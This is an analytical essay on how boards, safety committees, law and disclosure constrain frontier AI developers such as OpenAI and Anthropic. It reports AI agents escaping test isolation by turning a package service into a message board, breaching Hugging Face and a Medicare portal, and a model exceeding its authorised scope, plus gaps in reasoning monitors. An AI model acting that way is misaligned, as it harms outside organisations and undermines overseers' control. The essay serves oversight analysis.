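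The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. They were defeated because they could not make anyone keep working for the company, not because they lost a shareholder vote. Without its staff, OpenAI would have been of little use to the directors, whether they cared about profit or safety. Fried argued that they also damaged their own cause. They had thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, but he stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left.

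The case is weaker evidence about the power to stop a release. Dismissing a chief executive is about the most drastic thing a board can do, whereas delaying one model by two months would leave everybody's job intact. The directors also gave staff no specific danger to weigh against the value of their shares. A board that could point to a failed safety test might get more support.

That weekend, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concluded from the same events that it is dangerous to assume that real power in an AI company matches power on paper. Anthropic's employees now own far more than OpenAI's did in 2023, so they have at least as much reason to resist a board that puts the company's value at risk.

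Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter counted only three companies that have ever let guardians of a mission override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, and it later spun off its ice cream business. At both OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, the guardians used their power against the owners or managers and ended up further from what they wanted. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they are a reason not to treat a legal power as proof that its holder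 will prevail.

### The power that OpenAI's Foundation holds now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint all of the company's directors, while Anthropic's trust can appoint only some of Anthropic's.

These terms came from both the Foundation and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states and had to be satisfied before the restructuring could go ahead. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware published a list of conditions, and Rob Bonta of California agreed on similar ones with the company.

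Under Delaware's conditions, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. When deciding safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, whereas an ordinary public benefit corporation's directors would have to balance it with shareholders' financial interests.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before significantly changing its governance.

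On paper, this power is stronger than the trust's. The committee can stop a release itself, while Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors who may be outvoted. OpenAI's managers also cannot quietly cancel the committee's power, because a public official would hear of it in advance. But they could try to renegotiate. Fried said he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a reasonable price.

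The directors' limited independence is a more immediate weakness. Gioino reported in June 2026 that nearly every director of the Foundation also sat on the company's board, and that Altman had selected that board. Delaware's conditions gave the Foundation a year to find at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not also sit on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards might approve a commercial plan at the company and then have to decide at the Foundation whether to stop it. They also depend on management for much of what they know about a model.

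Fried considers these directors no more constrained than those who dismissed Altman. He doesn't expect the current directors to do anything drastic, but he worries about their successors because a governance structure has to last for decades. For outsiders who read the structure as a signal, this means OpenAI has given the power to people who could use it against management but probably won't.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

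The other large American developers have no comparable trust or foundation. Google belongs to Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that Mark Zuckerberg has shares with extra votes at Meta. Musk has dominant voting control of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

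| Company | Who appoints the directors | Who can halt a release | Who can override them | Are the rules public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust has four seats, one of them subject to the founders' influence; the founders effectively control three | Managers and the board; the trust acts through its directors | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust | Charter yes; trust agreement not public in October 2026 |
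| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Managers, the board and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation can replace the company's directors; changes to the structure require notice to an attorney general | Delaware's conditions yes |
| Google | Alphabet's shareholders | Managers and the board | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Alphabet's charter yes |
| Meta | Shareholders, chiefly Zuckerberg | Managers and the board | Zuckerberg | Charter yes |
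| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders, chiefly Musk | Managers and the board | Musk | Charter yes |

At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls the election of the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Such a board can advise him and ask awkward questions, but it is unlikely to stop a release he is determined to make. This doesn't mean that either man is careless. A chief executive with complete control can also delay a model without asking anyone, even if shareholders complain. But outsiders learn very little about his intentions from the structure, because he has given up none of his control.

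Anthropic falls between these companies and OpenAI. Four founders together can decide an ordinary shareholder vote, as one man can at Meta or SpaceX, but they can't choose most of the board.

### The pause pledge

Safety frameworks are easier to revoke than share classes, and Anthropic has revoked the most demanding promise in its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

According to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with published goals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.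 Nine months later, on the day of the listing, Hindustan Times quoted a promise from chief executive Dario Amodei that was closer to the original commitment.

| | Policy of September 2023 | Policy of February 2026 | Amodei in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Pause development if safeguards fall behind the models | Publish "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and grade the company against them | Pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" |
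| If rivals press ahead | Pause anyway | No pause without a significant lead | "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" |
| Who decides whether the models are safe enough | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Amodei's promise is broader than either policy, but it sets no test that a model could fail. An outsider who thought Anthropic had released a model too early could not prove that the company lacked confidence in it. Making the promise publicly constrains Amodei a little, since a flagrant breach would embarrass him, but a careless chief executive could have made the same promise and expected never to be caught breaking it.

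The promise is also hard to reconcile with the prospectus. After a close reading, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would slow the frontier of AI only as part of an industry-wide effort. The company also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Both positions can be honest if Amodei means that Anthropic will take time to test each model and still try to keep up. But they conflict if testing takes so long that a competitor gets ahead, and the February policy removed the pause for that situation.

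Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", because one company's pause does not make the world safer while the others continue. A pause by the most careful developer could raise overall risk by handing the lead to a less careful one. Dropping the pledge is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic became careless, but much stronger evidence that outsiders should not rely on such pledges, since the company withdrew this one when keeping it threatened to become expensive. Anthropic's valuation had risen from about $4 billion to $380 billion in the meantime, although Tech Trenches did not claim that the money caused the change.

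The trust was already in place when Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its trustees may have agreed with Kaplan, or they may have objected and been unable to stop him. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't judge from this episode how effective the trust is.

### Pauses and a withheld model

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

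A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training had evaded a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. Later that month, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

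Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Nobody has publicly established whether executives or directors made these decisions, which the companies announced in their own names. If OpenAI's executives chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, that is evidence that they were trying to control the risk, but it doesn't show whether the Foundation's committee could have forced them to. If the committee forced the decision on unwilling executives, it would be the best evidence yet that a control right at a frontier developer is binding.

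A withheld model is better evidence of care than a committee is, whoever decided to withhold it. A company can set up a committee and hope that it never interferes, but it cannot shelve a finished model without losing revenue and giving competitors time. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers that find a serious fault withhold the model 60% of the time if they are careful and 15% of the time if they are careless. The likelihood ratio is 4, which would raise an outsider's estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to 80%. The common committee in the earlier example raised it only to 53%.

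The ratio is lower if a careless company had other reasons to hold the model back. The most obvious is liability. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could hardly have claimed to be surprised if a new model broke into someone else's systems, and it already faced wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT. Product quality is another possibility, because a business that gives an agent access to its files does not want it to act outside its instructions. Publicity may also have played a part, since a cautious decision looks good to regulators and future shareholders. If these motives would lead a careless developer to withhold the model 45% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the outsider's estimate rises only to 57%.

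Amodei has conceded that these doubts are hard to dispel. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei listed costly choices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and acknowledged that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for each. thezvi accepted that the choices were expensive and did not think them cynical, but he believed that circumstances had forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

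A delay is stronger evidence that the power to stop a release is binding if the fault would not have bothered customers, a lawsuit was unlikely, and a rival took the lead while the company waited. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra meets the first two conditions poorly.

The shelving also revealed that OpenAI had trained a model that was unreliable in the company's own tests, so an outsider might reasonably become both more confident in the company's efforts and more worried about the level of risk. A pause in training is even weaker evidence about the eventual danger, because OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

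Outsiders also can't tell whether a board's veto is binding just from the fact that the board has never blocked a release. Managers who expect a refusal may drop a risky plan before any director sees it, so the veto can work without being used. But a board that is afraid to refuse would also never block a release. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know what managers proposed, what they changed beforehand and what the directors heard about it.

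## What a safety committee learns from management

Even a binding veto is useful only if the people who hold it learn of the risk, which is the argument's third premise. Most directors work part-time and have other jobs. They read papers that managers have prepared, and they mostly meet the staff whom managers choose to bring.

Outsiders therefore face two information asymmetries. Staff know things the board doesn't, and the board knows things the public doesn't. A company that published everything its directors heard would remove only the second asymmetry.

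### How an honest committee can be wrong

In an invented example, two developers each submit 100 models to their safety committees. At the careful developer, 20 models have a serious fault. Staff notice 16 of the faults, and managers report 12 of these to the committee. The committee clears the other 88 models, of which 8, or 9%, are faulty. At the careless developer, 40 models have a serious fault and staff notice 32, but managers report only 8. Its committee clears 92 models, of which 32, or 35%, are faulty.

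Both committees are honest and object to every fault they hear about, but the careless developer's committee hears about fewer faults and so objects less often. An outsider who counted objections would wrongly conclude that the careless developer was safer. Reading more carefully wouldn't help the directors much, because the papers they receive on a faulty model look like those on a sound one. The directors need some way to learn of the 24 faults that staff noticed but managers didn't report.

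A safety committee can fail to learn about a fault even if nobody lies. For example, a tester might write three pages about the fault, her manager might condense them to a line, and an executive who believes a fix is coming might leave that line out. Managers who want to release the model will also believe this more readily.

### What OpenAI's earlier board did not hear

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, told the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

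Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the dismissal, rejected the former directors' account. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Even if the review is right about why the directors acted, they could still have been badly informed about safety.

In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about a 52-page memo he had written for the company's independent directors. Sutskever, a co-founder, was both chief scientist and a director in 2023. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever said most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He said he had believed her but realised in hindsight that his knowledge was second-hand.

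Sutskever's testimony supports Toner on one point, since the independent directors were relying on material that executives gave them without the chief executive's knowledge. It also weakens the accusations, because he had not checked them all. Although he worked at the company full-time and sat on its board, he had to take a colleague's word for much of what he told the other directors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

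OpenAI formed the present committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its first four members (OpenAI, 2024), so the chief executive was to help make recommendations about his own company's safety. That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee without him. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

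The committee's members are not fully independent of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found that Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required the nonprofit to have a second such director within a year. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026, could be that director if he stays off the company's board.

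On paper, the committee has strong rights to information. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), its chair, Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever the board regularly receives, plus anything else the board gets about safety and security. These rights give him access comparable to a director's, but they don't help him if managers withhold information from the board.

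Another clause, which could help more, lets the nonprofit call on the company's employees, research and models as far as it reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore send its own staff to question engineers or read test logs. But it would need such staff, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants.

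OpenAI has described the committee's work mainly in terms of releases. In 2024 it promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major models. But Kolter said his remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", according to Fortune (2025), and the memorandum includes model development as well as release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, is vaguer about when the committee gets involved. It says safety decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, and overseen by the committee.

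The best evidence that the committee does more than listen also comes from sworn testimony. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said that management had not pushed back. A committee that asks for more data suspects that its papers are incomplete, and the careless developer's directors in the example failed to suspect this. However, OpenAI has not published which models Kolter meant or what worried the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether it caught dangers that managers had missed.

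Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that his arrival should not be taken as an expert's endorsement, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Other developers have disclosed less about their directors' role in safety. Anthropic has named the two members of its committee for safety and risk. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy also required managers to share major decisions about safeguards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind has described two safety councils, but executives and senior researchers sit on them, so the councils are part of management. Meta's February 2025 safety framework left release decisions to senior leaders, and xAI's framework assigned individual risks to members of staff.

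### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of how bad news travels inside a frontier developer. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone, without open internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents turned Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, into a message board and used it to reach the internet.

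Staff came across the problem several times before the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that reached the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
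| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had taken | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

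The entry for 5 July matters most. OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet one team had seen agents using the board in May, and other staff had identified it eight days earlier. The information was lost between staff and their own managers, before it could reach a director. Managers could therefore have assured the committee in good faith that they had fixed the problem.

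OpenAI has accepted much of this criticism, admitting "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios, summarizing the findings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI's two documents contain almost nothing about the board. According to the technical report, the teams that dealt with the attack reported regularly to executive leadership. The report mentions the Safety and Security Committee once, in a general paragraph near the end about safety oversight bodies. That paragraph does not specify when the committee learned of the attack or whether anyone told it about the events of May, June or 5 July. The shorter post does not mention the directors.

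The outside investigation could not fill this gap. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its subject as the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week began after the early warnings and ended before OpenAI discovered the attack, so it left out most of what managers and directors might have done.

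The committee may have heard nothing before 20 July, in which case the third premise failed for almost two months. Or managers may have told it about the trouble on 5 July and it let the tests resume, in which case it had some information and misjudged it. The first seems more likely, since the managers in charge did not grasp the problem themselves. Either failure would lower an outsider's confidence in the committee's control of the risk. Better reporting would help with the first, and more expert directors with the second.

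The model behind most of the attack was also an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. If leaders brief the committee mainly before major releases, the committee might never have discussed that model. In that case, its authority over model development would have been of little use.

OpenAI has since written stricter rules for its staff. If responders to the most severe alerts cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also promised to specify which teams must respond and who can approve a restart. But the published plan doesn't list any event that must automatically be reported to the committee. A rule like that would be simple to write. For instance, it could require a report within a day whenever an agent gets out of its test environment.

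In June, agents built on OpenAI's models also gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It later apologised for mishandling its response, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*.

The dates show two separate failures. From June to August, managers could not have told the directors anything because the company itself did not know. OpenAI then knew for between ten days and six weeks before it told the Australian government, whereas it had told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. If the committee heard about Medicare in August, it could have pressed for an earlier warning. Otherwise, managers alone decided how long the government would wait.

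### Ways around management

Banks and many other companies divide risk management into three "lines of defence". Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022) applies this model to AI developers. The first line is the people who create the risk and have to manage it day to day, such as the research team running a test. The second line is the specialists in risk, safety and compliance who advise and challenge that team. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two work.

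Internal auditors are employees who report to the board rather than to the executives whose work they examine. Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that these auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs to the second line because it makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The second line also included the company's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A director who heard only from managers might have struggled to tell which account was right. An internal auditor could have asked who was now doing each of the team's jobs.

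An auditor might also have caught the trouble in May and June without understanding the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's automatic monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not run on the tests that led to the attack. Anyone who compared a list of all tests with a list of monitored tests would have found the gap. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

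Schuett also described the limits of internal audit. It slows work down, senior managers can capture it, and its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices. The last limit is serious in AI because few people are qualified to examine the safeguards around a frontier model, and most of them probably already work for developers. Outside auditors can supply some of the missing expertise, but they see only what the developer lets them see, as the week-long window at OpenAI illustrates.

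Directors can also talk to safety staff without the staff's managers in the room. These meetings take little effort to arrange, and California's memorandum appears to allow them, because it gives the nonprofit access to the company's employees. They work better if the head of safety doesn't depend on the chief executive for her job. International standards for banks, for example, call for the board to approve the removal of a chief risk officer.

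A whistleblower channel lets staff raise concerns without being asked. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must pass the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives directors a source of information that managers do not compile, but quarterly reports can arrive too late. At OpenAI, everything from the first message on the board to the attack fit within a quarter, so directors could have received the reports only after the attack.

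These channels convey little information if staff are afraid to use them. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

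Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But the harm to the committee depends partly on what the remaining staff believe, because an engineer who thinks colleagues were fired for speaking candidly will be less candid. The committee therefore has its own reason to investigate the dismissals and tell staff what it finds.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors of Delaware companies have a legal duty to try to stay informed, and they risk liability if they make no effort to do so. The duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after its employees allegedly made illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for keeping them informed, but that only a sustained or systematic failure would make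 them liable. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, and for two decades they nearly always lost.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. Three people died after a listeria outbreak in the plants of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers handled safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because a system that informed only managers did not meet the board's own duty to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" to a company that sold only food.

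*In re Boeing* (2021) applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing set up a board safety committee only after the second crash. The shareholders alleged that before the crashes no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks, the board set aside no regular time for safety, and employees' safety complaints had no way of reaching the directors. The court let the claim over the board's reporting system go ahead, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

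Under this duty, whether directors have a system matters more than how good it is. Because shareholders must show bad faith, a director who set up a committee, received its reports and misunderstood them will normally win. Shareholders usually build these cases on board minutes, so minutes that record a safety presentation every quarter are a strong defence, even if the presentations were poor. When hackers got into the software company SolarWinds, the board had not discussed cybersecurity for 26 months. A Delaware judge thought the reporting poor but dismissed the shareholders' claim in 2022, partly because the board had assigned cybersecurity to committees.

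A competent lawyer will therefore advise every developer to form a safety committee and schedule its meetings. Careless companies have as much reason as careful ones to follow that advice, so having such a committee is only weak evidence that a company is careful.

*Marchand* is a counterargument to this pessimism. The court required a genuine effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring the risk most central to the business, and it did not accept Blue Bell's manuals and inspections as a substitute. It is hard to deny that model safety is mission critical at a frontier developer whose own prospectus warns of catastrophe. A committee that existed only on paper might not protect its members from liability, and directors who ignored clear warnings could be liable even with a good reporting system. The duty therefore constrains the most careless boards somewhat.

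It is less useful for telling a mediocre system from a good one, since the court asks whether directors tried. The remedy also belongs to the company and its shareholders, not to the people a catastrophe would harm. It applies even less directly to OpenAI's committee, which belongs to a nonprofit without shareholders. If the committee's members neglected their task, the attorneys general would probably have to act. They could meet regularly, question managers closely and keep full minutes, and still never hear what the on-call staff had found on 27 June.

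## What disclosure reveals, and what it leaves out

Even if OpenAI's directors had heard what the on-call staff found on 27 June, investors and regulators would still have depended on the company to disclose it. The argument's fourth premise is that outsiders receive a truthful account of what insiders learn. This premise can fail even if the company says nothing false, because a company usually chooses which facts to publish. Outsiders therefore need to know what the company was required to disclose, as well as what consequences it would have faced for lying.

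### What a false statement costs

Frontier developers describe their safety work in blog posts, safety frameworks, and more detailed documents about particular models. A system card, usually published on the day of a model's release, explains how the developer tested the model and what it found. In a risk report, a developer argues at greater length how much danger its models pose. Developers disclose some facts only to regulators and others in a prospectus.

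Until recently, developers risked little more than embarrassment if their own publications misled people. For example, Obsolete reported that in September 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the fourth level of its safeguards, by the time its models reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it had published broad thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic did not mention the dropped promise in its main list of policy changes, though a marked-up copy linked from the list showed it. Anyone who relied on the original document would have been wrong about what the company still promised, even though Anthropic hadn't lied.

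Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

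| Kind of disclosure | Who sees it | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Everyone | Up to $1 million in California if it concerns catastrophic risk; fraud claims from investors once the shares trade |
| Safety framework | Everyone | The same; California can also fine a large developer for not following its framework |
| System card or risk report | Everyone, sometimes with passages removed | The same as for a blog post |
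| Report to a regulator | The regulator | Up to $1 million in California; up to 3% of worldwide revenue in the European Union |
| Prospectus | Investors | Buyers' losses, up to the price they paid; prison for a wilful lie |

California's fine alone would hardly deter a careless developer. thezvi put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. But a public finding that the company had lied would damage its reputation and help investors who wanted to sue.

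Investors in a listed company can sue even over a blog post if they can show that the company deliberately or recklessly misled them about something important. Such suits mostly fail when the statement is vague, because American courts tend to treat a phrase like "committed to safety" as sales talk. A specific number is more credible than a vague assurance because it exposes the company to more legal risk.

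### What the law makes developers publish

A penalty for lying does little if a company can stay silent, so SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large models to publish a safety framework. They must review it every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. If this rule had applied earlier, Anthropic would probably have had to explain why it dropped the ASL-4 promise.

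With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures it carries out its framework. It could do so by naming a committee and listing its duties. It does not have to disclose how often the committee met, what it heard or whether it ever stopped a release.

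Other information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. Large developers send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and all frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI might therefore have argued that it had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, which is not known to have injured anyone.

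New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a detailed report on the risks of each model. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public gets summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that answer its requests with misleading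 information. A fine of 3% of the $35 billion Anthropic earned in the year to September would be about $1 billion.

Regulators in Europe, and to a lesser extent in California, may therefore learn a good deal that investors never see.

### Why a prospectus is full of warnings

Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors make up 28% of its 335-page prospectus. SpaceX used about 38 of 277 pages, or 14%, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Liability law is a simpler explanation for the length of Anthropic's section than greater care or candor.

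Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus misstated an important fact or left out one it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover the fall in the value of their shares, up to the offer price. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated properly. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so if an omission caused a 10% fall, the claims could reach about $8 billion.

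Companies face no comparable penalty for exaggerating a risk, because an investor who read too many warnings and paid less for the shares has no loss to sue over. Warnings also protect the optimistic parts of a prospectus, because courts are less likely to find a forecast misleading when it comes with specific cautions.

Suppose, using invented figures, that leaving out a warning exposes a developer to an $8 billion claim if an accident occurs within three years. The chance of such an accident is 1% at a careful developer and 5% at a careless one. Including the warning therefore saves the careful developer $80 million in expected claims and the careless one $400 million. If the warning lowers the proceeds of the offering by $50 million, both developers will include it. The careless developer gains more from the warning, which is the reverse of what a costly signal requires.

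The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued that the prospectus still deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings about existential risk. It said those warnings had helped the company's brand for years, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement to potential investors. This is a fair point about facts that investors can check, such as who holds 50.1% of the votes. The prospectus also makes it harder for Anthropic to conceal a danger it knows about, but admitting to a danger is not evidence of being able to control it.

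A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Federal appeals judges let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook on this ground in 2021 and 2023. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that someone might inadvertently disable its safeguards, NDTV Profit reported. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that one set of safeguards had already been off. Filters meant to stop models helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had disclosed this in August, so it could hardly be accused of hiding it, but an investor who read only the prospectus warning would not have known about it.

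### Whether investors learn from the warnings

John Campbell and colleagues (2014) studied companies' annual reports from 2005 to 2008, the first years in which American regulators required a section on risk factors. Riskier companies wrote more about risk and concentrated on the kinds they faced. Investors also took these disclosures into account when assessing the companies. On this evidence, the length of Anthropic's risk-factor section mainly indicates how much danger the company faces.

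Specific warnings seem more useful. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured how much of each risk section consisted of names, places, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more of this detail, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risk.

Over time, however, companies have added a lot of less specific text. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the median annual report grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Risk factors were one of three subjects that accounted for almost all the growth.

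Investors may learn more from changes in the wording than from the wording itself. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared companies' successive reports from 1995 to 2014. Buying shares in companies that kept their text the same and betting against those that changed it would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than expected. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative, but investors were slow to notice them. Anthropic's first annual report may therefore be most useful for the warnings it adds, softens or drops.

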